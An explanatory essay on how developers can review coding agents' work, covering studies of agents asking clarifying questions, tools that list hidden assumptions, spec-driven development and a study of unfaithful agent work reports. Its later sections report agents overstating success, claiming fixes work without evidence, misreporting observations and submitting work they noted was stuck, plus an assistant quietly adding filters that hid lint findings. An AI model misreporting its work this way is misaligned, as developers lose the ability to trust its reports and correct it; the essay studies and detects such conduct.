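In all these projects, the person approving a patch had fairly little to work out. A SapFix reviewer knew that the patch was meant to stop a crash, and a global approver at Google knew which edit to expect. Someone reviewing a coding agent's patch may first have to work out what the ticket left undecided.

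A team can give an agent narrow tasks. For the Arm project, Christopher and colleagues built an agent called CogniPort that steps in only when a program fails to build or a test fails. They tested it by undoing each of 245 past commits and asking it to repair the damage, and it succeeded in 30% of cases. That figure is for a 2025 model and is probably out of date. The researchers also warned that a repair may be wrong in a way that no test catches, and that warning still applies.

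The patches were also small. The one for Ditto wrapped one existing line, which shut down a message processor, in a check that the processor was in use. A reviewer can read that in a minute. Agents can work in small steps too, and *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) cites Pomona, a system at Bloomberg that improves code through small pull requests.

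Splitting up the work helps less if the pieces depend on each other. Each of Rosie's pieces had to be safe to merge separately. But if an agent builds a new feature in 20 parts, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any part and still miss that the feature does the wrong thing. A small patch can also hide a large assumption, as the refund patch does in one line.

Having a known failure to fix is the condition that agents meet most easily, at least for bug reports, where they can start from a failing test as Repairnator did. Repairnator abandoned failures it could not reproduce. An agent asked for a new feature has no failure to start from, and a test it writes itself is not an outside check.

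The last condition, an owner who knew the code, is the hardest to keep. A developer on the GeoWebCache project merged Repairnator's first successful patch within 35 minutes of the researchers' check and remarked, "Weird, I thought I already fixed this". He could judge the patch quickly because he had been working on the same problem.

*Agentic process evidence* points out that review normally assumes an author who stays with the change and can answer questions about it later. No such author remains after an agent's session ends. If agents write most of a codebase, its official owners may also know it less well, because they have approved more of it than they have written. In *Explainable Software Bot Contributions*, Monperrus (2019) wanted bots to submit each patch with an explanation and examples of how it would change the program's behaviour. Today's agents readily write explanations, but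 the examples would be more useful to an owner whose knowledge of the code is fading. An example showing a refund with no payer might well prompt someone to ask about guests.

Google managed without owners in the last phase of its Arm project, but it had a uniform edit that one expert could understand and a monitoring system to catch failures. A team that merges many unrelated patches from an agent still needs people who can judge each one. People disagree about whether human reviewers can keep up with the current volume of patches. Cloudflare uses AI reviewers, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review.

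## Agents that ask before they code: the SWE-Clar experiment

An agent could save its reviewer some of this work by asking about gaps in a request before writing code. For the refund patch, one question about empty payer fields might have been enough, if the agent had noticed the gap and asked someone who knew about guest purchases.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps when agents ask questions before they code. They adapted 100 software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers, and had nine models take the freelancer's role. Each original job had paid at least $4,000.

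### A client with the full requirements

Each task starts with an incomplete request and a workspace with some files and data. The agent inspects these and questions a simulated client, a second language model that has the full requirements. The client answers only focused questions. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client has to ask which part the agent wants to discuss. A third model, the supervisor, checks each reply before the agent receives it. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but once it declares itself ready to build, it gets no more answers.

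The researchers then freeze everything the agent has learned and start two runs from that point. In one run, the agent writes the software, which must pass every hidden test to count as a success. In the other, the same model only answers questions about what the software should do. Each of the 512 questions, about five per task, covers one requirement. A judge model scores each answer 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partially correct and 0 if it is wrong.

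The runs are separate because a question can reveal a requirement. Li and colleagues give the made-up example of asking an agent which cancellations qualify for a refund. An agent that had planned to refund every cancellation would learn from the question that some don't qualify, and might write better code as a result. Asking after the agent had finished coding would cause a different problem, because the agent could read the answer off its own program.

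| Model | Tasks passed | Score on the questions | Single requirements passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
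| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

Even the best model failed a third of the projects. The models did much better on single requirements, but one failed requirement is enough to fail a project. The ranking of the top models is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 58% to 76%. The researchers also used Astra to help extract the requirements and write the tests. Two people checked the results for consistency, but the projects may still have been easier for Astra than for the other models.

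### How much the questions recovered

The researchers ran two of the cheapest models under two further conditions, one with no questions allowed and one with the full requirements provided at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 of the 100 tasks without questions, 49 with questions and 75 with the full requirements.

Luna therefore passed 75 − 6 = 69 fewer tasks when information was missing. Asking questions let it pass 49 − 6 = 43 more, which closed 43 / 69, or about 62%, of the gap. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5 tasks with information missing, 39 when it could ask questions and 71 with full information, so questions closed 34 / 66, or about 52%, of its gap.

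Luna still failed 51 tasks after asking questions. It failed 25 when given the full requirements, so roughly half of the 51 failures came from information it had not obtained or had not used properly, and the rest were coding failures.

The gain from 6 to 49 may overstate how much asking questions helps with real ambiguity. Some of the hidden details are about how to start the program and what inputs and outputs it needs, and an agent that gets one of these wrong can fail a test even if it understood the client's business.

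The agents also stopped asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, although the agent could have kept asking. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models later answered the question about it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

### Correct explanations and broken code

In task 053, Luna had to handle a history of records. It correctly wrote that malformed data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its code first converted its input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list. The program then returned empty results instead of raising an error.

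The reverse happened in task 015. Luna's description of a filter left out what should happen when nothing matches, so the judge marked the description partial, but the code handled that case correctly and passed the test.

Across the nine models, code passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements the model had explained correctly and 34% to 68% of those it had explained wrongly, so a wrong explanation is a good reason to inspect the code.

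A correct explanation is much weaker evidence, especially from a strong model. In the published figures, Astra's code passed for about 90% of the requirements that Astra explained correctly and about 89% of all requirements, so a correct explanation would hardly have changed an auditor's estimate of the chance that the code worked. Astra had correctly explained about two-thirds of the requirements its code failed.

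Some of this mismatch may be chance, because the explanation and the code came from separate runs and a model can make different choices each time. But a reviewer who asks a fresh session about an earlier session's patch faces the same problem.

An explanation is still useful for checking what the agent thinks the client wants. If the refund agent says it will reject every refund without a payer, a developer can object before the agent writes any code. But if the agent says guests will get their money back, someone still has to submit a guest refund to check that they do.

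### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The SWE-Clar agents had instructions to ask about missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do without such instructions. They had a language model shorten 500 issues from open-source Python projects, removing details that a programmer would need. Agents given the shortened issues almost never asked anything unless the researchers told them to.

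Encouraging models to ask questions didn't help most of them tell the short versions of the issues from the complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. When the researchers required questions, Sonnet 4's success rate on the short versions reached 89% of its rate on the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched the code for them anyway.

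Those models are now old, but newer ones also had trouble in a harder test. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask questions through a tool, which returned the missing information if a question matched one of the gaps.

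Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had full information, but only 9% when it had to ask for missing details. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 67% and 1%. Opus found 35% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 found 27%.

The drop is steep partly because of how Trinh and colleagues built the test. They kept only tasks that models could hardly ever pass without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent had an independent 35% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in fewer than 2% of attempts. The share of gaps found, though also low, is therefore a better guide to ordinary work than the pass rate.

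Some agents noticed a problem and carried on. In 45% of one class of Opus 4.6's failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A reviewer couldn't learn this from the diff but might find it in a session record that included the reasoning.

Training can improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that asked about a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. They tested it on only 30 unseen tasks of each kind.

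### Asking before coding or during it

Li and colleagues also let Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash alternate between asking and coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both agents' scores on the requirement questions fell as well. These drops are surprising because an agent learns more about a problem as it works.

The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers, but they did not test this directly. The comparison did not include stronger models, which might cope better with interruptions.

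Asking questions straight after reading the request isn't enough either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 database tasks, it found 11% of the gaps without access to the database and 61% when it could explore it. The agents in SWE-Clar could also inspect the workspace before coding began. Both studies are consistent with an agent exploring first, then asking, and only then writing code. The refund agent might have no reason to ask about guests until it had opened the checkout code.

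Some questions will still come late. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so almost a third came up later. An agent that gets a late answer should review the code it wrote based on the earlier assumption.

### Finding questions that change the program

An agent could ask many questions about any request, but most of the answers wouldn't affect the code. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, looks for the questions that matter by having a model write several programs from the same request and running them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the request may be ambiguous, and the model writes questions about the difference.

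ClarifyGPT may ask a needless question if the programs' outputs differ only because one has a bug. It also misses any assumption that all the programs share. If every version of the refund patch rejected empty payers, the outputs would not differ, and ClarifyGPT would not ask whether empty payers should be rejected.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions instead. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards any that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second. All six programs run on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. A result counts for an answer only if at least two of that answer's three programs produce it, which reduces the effect of a bug in one of them. The question is kept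 if the two answers lead to different results on at least one input.

For the refund function, one question would be what to do when the payer field is empty. The two answers might be to reject the refund or to look up the payer from the original purchase. Two of the inputs could give these made-up results:

| Input | Programs told to reject | Programs told to look up the payer | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
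| Payer is "Ana" | refund, refund, refund | refund, refund, refund | No |
| Payer is empty | reject, reject, crash | refund, refund, refund | Yes |

The second input shows that the answer matters, so the agent may ask. The crash doesn't affect this, because the other two programs agree. Before each question, the model also reviews the answers it has received and skips anything they settle.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 incomplete programming problems and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per problem. The incomplete problems came with lists of the questions that needed asking. Averaged over four models, their method asked 38% of the needed questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were needed. The corresponding figures were 28% and 17% for ClarifyGPT, and 19% and 42% for a plain instruction to ask when necessary.

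The improvement in the final code was much smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete problems with CONTRA and 62.5% with the plain instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57.3% and 56.1%, respectively. These differences are small enough that they could be noise. Even if they are real, most of the benefit of asking better questions was lost between getting the answers and writing the code. CONTRA still missed more than 60% of the needed questions.

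Fang and colleagues turned the method into a plugin that reviews a change after the agent has written it and lists the choices the request left open. In their demonstration, a developer asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent makes the library advertise every format an underlying package can handle, including zstd, which the developer never mentioned. A generated test shows that this behaves differently from adding Brotli alone. Writing the change cost $0.47, and the report and test added $0.23.

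### What a needless question costs

An agent should ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the damage a wrong guess would do, outweighs the interruption. If a developer needs five minutes to answer and repairing a wrong guess takes two hours, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is more than about 4% (5 / 120). The threshold is lower if customers would lose money before anyone noticed the mistake. It is much higher for the name of a temporary variable, which anyone can change later.

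An agent can use this rule only if it can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong, and the results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that current models often cannot. The GPT models in their study mostly acted on false beliefs without seeing anything to ask about.

Trinh and colleagues penalise excessive questions by using as their main score the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that hit a gap) and recall (the share of gaps found). Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 / 50, or 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80), about 14.5%. The score gives precision and recall equal weight, but a team that handles refunds would probably accept many more needless questions than a team building a prototype.

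The number of interruptions matters too. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives an agent full credit for recovering a missing detail in its first turn, 0.63 in its second and 0.5 in its third. Among the older models tested, GPT5-Coder needed about 1.5 turns on average to recover a detail and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, largely because GPT5-Coder grouped its questions.

More questions don't reliably produce better software, even when asking carries no penalty. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents built whole projects from vague requests. In a trial on 50 smaller projects, the model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the test cases with a limit of eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. It learned more requirements with a limit of 24 than with 16 but passed slightly fewer tests, although a three-point drop in a single trial may be chance.

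Giving the agent tests to run helped far more. When Peng and colleagues put example inputs and expected outputs in the workspace as ready-made test files, the pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could already get the same examples by asking, but the files let it check its work as it went. A developer who answers a question about guest refunds would therefore do well to include a test. Without those files, the best model passed only 38.2% of the test cases on the full set of 480 projects.

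### Limits of a simulated client

In all of these experiments, a language model or a script answers the agent's questions in place of a person. This makes the experiments easier to repeat, but the choice of stand-in affects the results. When Peng and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, GLM-5.1's pass rate ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. GLM-5.1 produced its worst software with the user model that revealed the most requirements.

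Simulated clients also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, the supervisor sent back the client's first replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 53.5% of those replies were wrong. That is about 300 errors, or 7% of all first replies, even though the client had the complete requirements. The true number may be higher because the supervisor may have missed some errors. Revision reduced the 300 errors to about 58.

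Real clients are also harder to deal with than the simulated ones, who reply at once, never lose patience and know what they want. Li and colleagues kept each client's requirements fixed throughout a task, using the final version where the original client had changed their mind. A developer asked about empty payer fields late on a Friday may reply "just reject them" without thinking about guests. The assumption would then be explicit, and a named person would have made the decision, but the guests still wouldn't get their refunds.

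## Agents that list their assumptions: AssumptionMiner and written specifications

An agent that can't get a considered answer on a Friday evening could instead make the choice itself, finish the work and tell the developer what it assumed. This interrupts nobody, and the developer can object later. The refund agent in Melo's example does this when it flags its assumption about empty payer identifiers.

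*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that produces such lists automatically. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and an alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently on at least one input. Rejecting empty payers meets this definition, but choosing a variable name doesn't.

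### From a login request to a revised program

Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, which keeps the user logged in. A typical program has fewer than a dozen lines and contains at least five assumptions. One is that MD5 is good enough for storing passwords. Websites normally store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and MD5 is an old hashing method that attackers can easily defeat. A program that uses it would still pass any test of whether users can log in.

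The published algorithm produces the code and the list in two steps, although Wu presents them as products of a single step. First, a model writes the program. Then a model receives the request and the finished code, and is told to list every design decision the request didn't require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. Each entry also includes a category, a reason for the choice, and ratings of confidence and severity.

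Wu developed the six categories from 30 samples of generated code. The table shows the share of 180 test tasks with at least one assumption in each category.

| Category | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | The caller never passes an empty list |
| Error policy | 81% | After three failed logins, the program raises a bare exception |
| Performance | 76% | The program searches its records one by one |
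| Data format | 75% | The session token is a plain random identifier with no expiry date |
| Persistence | 4% | Sessions exist only in memory |
| Security | 3% | The program hashes passwords with MD5 |

To trace an entry to the code, the tool takes keywords from the entry's description and alternatives, such as "MD5" and "bcrypt" (a much stronger hashing method). It parses the program into a syntax tree, which breaks the code into nested parts such as functions, assignments and calls. It then searches the kinds of part that usually implement the entry's category for those keywords. If a matching part is long, the tool narrows it to the lines that contain the keywords. For the MD5 entry, it finds the body of the function that hashes passwords.

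If the developer selects bcrypt, the tool sends a model the old and new descriptions, the affected code and five lines on either side, then pastes the model's answer back into the program. Wu measured how much of the text changed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). This revision scored 0.40, compared with 0.85 when a model rewrote the whole program.

A small edit can leave related code out of date. In this example, the entry about failed logins referred to the old hashing code, which had since changed. If the site already had users, their stored MD5 hashes also wouldn't work with bcrypt, so someone would have to decide how those users log in. Wu doesn't discuss this problem.

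### How accurate the lists were

Wu tested the tool on 180 short Python tasks, 150 from two standard collections and 30 new ones designed to leave important choices open. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced a reference list of 676 assumptions. Two developers, one of them an author of the paper, checked the 111 assumptions listed for the 30 new tasks and removed two.

Combining the lists of two open models gave the best result that didn't depend on GPT-4o. It scored 0.816 on F1, the same average of precision and recall that Trinh and colleagues use. Extracting assumptions from the programs' comments scored only 0.225.

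However, an entry counts as correct in the 0.816 score if its category matches, even if it describes a different assumption. A program that ignored the code and reported one assumption in each of the four common categories for every task would do just as well. It would make 4 × 180 = 720 guesses. Based on the shares in the table, about 572 of them would match, giving an F1 score of 2 × 572 / (720 + 676), or about 0.82.

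Wu also reports a stricter score, which requires the two descriptions to be similar in meaning. The combined models scored 0.66, so they missed about a third of the reference assumptions, and about a third of their own entries matched no reference assumption. Even this score is approximate, because software judged the similarity and its judgments matched a person's on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. Wu had used the same pairs to set the software's threshold.

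True coverage may be even lower. The two developers judged the entries GPT-4o had proposed, and their corrections added no new ones, so the benchmark doesn't count a miss when the tool fails to find an assumption that GPT-4o overlooked. The benchmark also has only five security assumptions, too few to show how well the tool finds the kind that matters most.

The tool located the right lines 57% of the time on the 109 entries that people had checked, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search. Asking a language model to find the lines raised the rate to 64%.

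Revising an assumption through AssumptionMiner changed less code than giving an ordinary instruction to edit the program (average scores of 0.24 and 0.31). But one in six of AssumptionMiner's revised programs didn't compile, while all the ordinary edits did. Wu didn't test whether the revised programs did what the new assumption required. On this evidence, a developer who wants to change an assumption should ask for an ordinary edit and use the list only to decide what to change. Newer models would probably produce better lists, but Wu didn't measure whether a list helps developers make better decisions.

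### Contracts, decision records and Ariane 5

Wu modelled the entries on architectural decision records, short documents that describe a major software design choice, the reasons for it, the alternatives and the consequences. People write these by hand, so they rarely cover small choices such as what a function returns when it finds nothing. Wu suggests storing the generated entries beside the code as a log of these small choices.

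Another old method, design by contract, puts assumptions in the code itself. A precondition must be true when another part of the program calls a routine, and a postcondition is what the routine guarantees in return. An invariant must stay true from one call to the next. In languages that support contracts, the computer can check these conditions as the program runs. The refund function could have a precondition that the payer isn't empty. If a caller then sent an empty payer, the failed check would show that the error was in the caller.

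The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because a team reused code without rechecking its assumptions. On 4 June 1996, the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected only four to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three within range.

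Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but the error shut down the backup guidance computer and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran the same software. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

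The project's partners had agreed to leave the variables unprotected, but the source code didn't explain why. The Inquiry Board concluded that the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software made about values from the equipment, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

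Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blame the Ariane 5 failure on the reuse of a routine without a contract. They would have written the limit into the routine as a precondition. They argue that any competent quality team would then have checked every call against it, and that running the check during testing might also have caught the error. The testing argument is weaker because a precondition fails in a test only if the test supplies a bad value, and no test used Ariane 5's trajectory. Meyer later said it would be silly to claim that only contracts could have found the flaw.

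An assumption about refunds could become false in the same way. Suppose a developer correctly confirms in October that every purchase has a payer, but the shop introduces guest purchases in December. The refund code hasn't changed, and nobody has a reason to reopen October's pull request. A precondition requiring a payer would fail on the first guest refund and could trigger an alert identifying the broken assumption.

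### Reviewing a specification before any code exists

Developers can also settle many of these choices before the agent starts coding. In specification-driven development, a person can review the specification, a plan for building the software and a list of tasks before any code exists. GitHub's Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec provide templates for these documents.

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that this way of working barely existed before 2025 and now appears in more than 70,000 public GitHub repositories. A template shows where to put information but not whether there is enough of it. EPIC's 40 practices are meant to help with this, and are grouped under four headings: expressive, precise, interpretable and compartmentalized.

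Developers should give measurable limits. One project's specification requires query results within five seconds for networks of up to 500 devices, which leaves the agent much less to guess than "fast" would. Other practices include marking undecided points as needing clarification, stating what to do when an outside service fails, and linking each task to the requirement it serves. The refund service's specification might state that guests get their money back on the original card. If nobody had decided this, a marker would show the reviewer that it was still open.

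Claudino and colleagues used an international standard for software requirements and the guidance for nine specification tools to define ten qualities. They scored 114 open-source repositories on each quality from 0 to 3 and derived the practices from the best-scoring documents. They then compared the practices with 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources, but this did not lead them to add any.

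They also compared repositories with high and low total scores. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | Lowest-scoring third | Highest-scoring third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines, from an automatic code checker | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, from the same checker | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 |
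| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

The difference in bugs per 1,000 lines is small enough to be due to chance. Across all the repositories, specification scores correlated only weakly with these measures, with absolute values of about 0.2 or less. Claudino and colleagues didn't control for differences between projects and don't claim that better specifications caused the better results. Projects with more contributors may have better specifications because more people need to read them. The bug-fix figures also depend on how developers label their commits, since the researchers counted commit messages that began with words such as "fix".

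In interviews with 15 practitioners, a majority agreed with every practice. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Another thought that agents could now work out many of these details themselves. The researchers recruited the practitioners through their own network and referrals, and didn't ask anyone to apply EPIC to a project. The study therefore supports the practices as a sensible checklist, but it doesn't show that adopting them reduces faults.

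Reviewing a specification also can't reveal what an agent decides later, while coding. Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* describes a developer who asked an assistant for a simple lint rule, which flags a particular pattern in code. The assistant added filters that hid some of the findings, and the developer noticed only because an unfamiliar constant scrolled past. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests teams need a list of assumptions after coding as well as a specification before it.

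### Making the list worth reading

A list can leave out the most important assumption. In one of Wu's examples, the tool missed the line `users = {}`, which keeps user accounts only in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts. Nothing in the line's wording suggests storage. A team could require the agent to fill in all six categories for every change, writing "none" where nothing applies, so that a reviewer notices when the agent reports nothing about storage. A model from a different company could also read the code and make its own list. Neither method guarantees a complete list, so a reviewer should still read any code that handles money or access.

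More complete lists are also longer. Wu's programs averaged 3.8 assumptions in 10.7 lines, and at that rate a 500-line change would have almost 180. The real number is probably lower, since one decision can govern many lines, but few reviewers would read even 90. One practitioner in the EPIC study doubted that anyone would read everything agents write.

Teams can shorten the list by settling recurring choices, such as how functions report errors, in the agent's standing instructions. They can also leave out entries where a different choice would make no practical difference. More than a fifth of Wu's reference assumptions concern performance, and some of these affect only speed or memory use. AssumptionMiner colours entries by severity, but a model assigns the ratings, so the team should decide for itself which subjects always come first.

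The agent may also write the list to fit the code. AssumptionMiner prompts a model for the reason behind each choice, but the model is given only the request and the finished program, so its reasons are plausible guesses. An architect who writes a decision record can usually remember the real reasons. The guesses do little harm if the developer only wants to know how the program behaves, but they could mislead a developer who wants to know what the agent checked.

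To guard against this, the agent could list its assumptions before coding and save them where it can't change them. Comparing that list with a second one, made from the finished code, would show which choices the first left out. The team can also check the agent's stated reasons against the session record, since agents sometimes give false accounts of what they did.

Descriptions of the code can be wrong too. In another of Wu's examples, the tool reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. A test could issue a token, move the program's clock forward two hours and try the token again, and if the program accepts it, the entry is false.

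The refund agent's assumption combines a factual claim about its callers with a choice. To test the claim, the team can add the precondition to a test copy of the service and replay last month's refund requests. One guest refund would disprove the claim, but a month without any would be only weak support, just as Ariane 4's successful flights were little evidence about Ariane 5.

Testing can't determine how guest refunds should be handled, so a developer has to decide the expected result before a test of them can serve as an outside check.

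## Whether agents report their own work accurately

Developers who don't follow an agent step by step learn what it did mainly from its work report, the agent's account of what it changed, checked and achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing because some database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other code looks for them. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors.

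When the developer complained, the agent reread the routine. The routine split a file of SQL, the language programs use to instruct databases, into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine discarded all the instructions and created no tables.

The agent had made the edit it described, but it had no evidence that the edit worked. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the session record contradicts it or doesn't support it. A true claim can therefore be unfaithful, as when an agent correctly says that its code passes a test it never ran.

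### Two samples from the same collection

Yang and colleagues took their sessions from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The sessions come from open-source developers who installed the logging tool Entire and chose to publish their logs. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Yang and colleagues cite the first version, from April, which had about 6,000 sessions.

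In 41% of the sessions in the larger version, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed. A developer who works this way may know little about the code beyond what the agent reports.

**Withdrawn claims.** In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find places where developers objected to something an agent did. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these objections labelled "inaccurate self-reporting" and kept those in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims, of which 339 had records complete enough to classify.

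Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had any. After they removed reports that weren't about the agent's work or that they couldn't classify, 435 remained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of these, or 37%. Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The withdrawn claims show what kinds of mistakes agents make in their reports, but they can't show how often agents make them, because all of these claims were mistakes. The random reports give an estimate of the frequency, although the study doesn't sort the unfaithful claims in them by kind.

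### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

The table shows how Yang and colleagues classified the 339 withdrawn claims. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its code to a branch that the pull request didn't use |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when the folder held ten |
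| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, although no check had isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was of an older version |

Agents overstated their success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent reported finishing work that was still incomplete. In 71, the software didn't work under a condition that the agent had said it would handle. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page explicitly requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

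In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result, as in the database example. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work and passed tests. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before pushing the code to the wrong place. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests passed would have found nothing wrong. It's more useful to check what the tests covered and which version of the code they ran on.

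Yang and colleagues found the claims through users' challenges, which probably affects the 69% figure. A user soon notices when a program still crashes, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug it fixed. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those users challenged.

### The cost of following up

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the false report in 286 of the cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer (median 3). The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools (median 5.6), and more than 32 minutes in a tenth of the cases. These times exclude time the developer spent reading, thinking or typing.

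Much of this work would have been necessary even if the agent had reported accurately. The developer with the missing tables, for example, would still have needed a working routine. An accurate report would have prevented the failed restart and the exchange that followed, but the data can't show how much of the 12.7 minutes they took.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Some users were presumably annoyed that the software was broken, regardless of what the agent had reported.

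Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted. Tang and colleagues studied all kinds of problems between developers and agents, 1,504 of which were visibly resolved within the session. Agents fixed 3% of these on their own and 91% after the developer objected. The developer took over in the rest.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims before a user does. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which receives the complete report and the session record before it, but nothing that came later, such as a complaint from the user.

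The model first picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict. It then checks each one against the agent's edits, commands and outputs, using the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason. For the database report, it would have to detect that the agent had added the calls without running anything that showed the tables existed.

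As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the random reports, using their own labels as the correct answers. The main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for identifying unfaithful and faithful claims, so a tool can't do well by calling everything faithful. The last two rows of the table give approximate counts calculated from the published percentages, which imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful.

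| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 60 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 40 | about 80 |

A reviewer who checked only the claims that FaithDetector flagged would read about 460 of the 2,356 claims and find about 420 of the 480 unfaithful ones. The roughly 60 unfaithful claims they would miss could include something important.

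In one report, an agent claimed that a list had infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected this error, but the baseline missed it.

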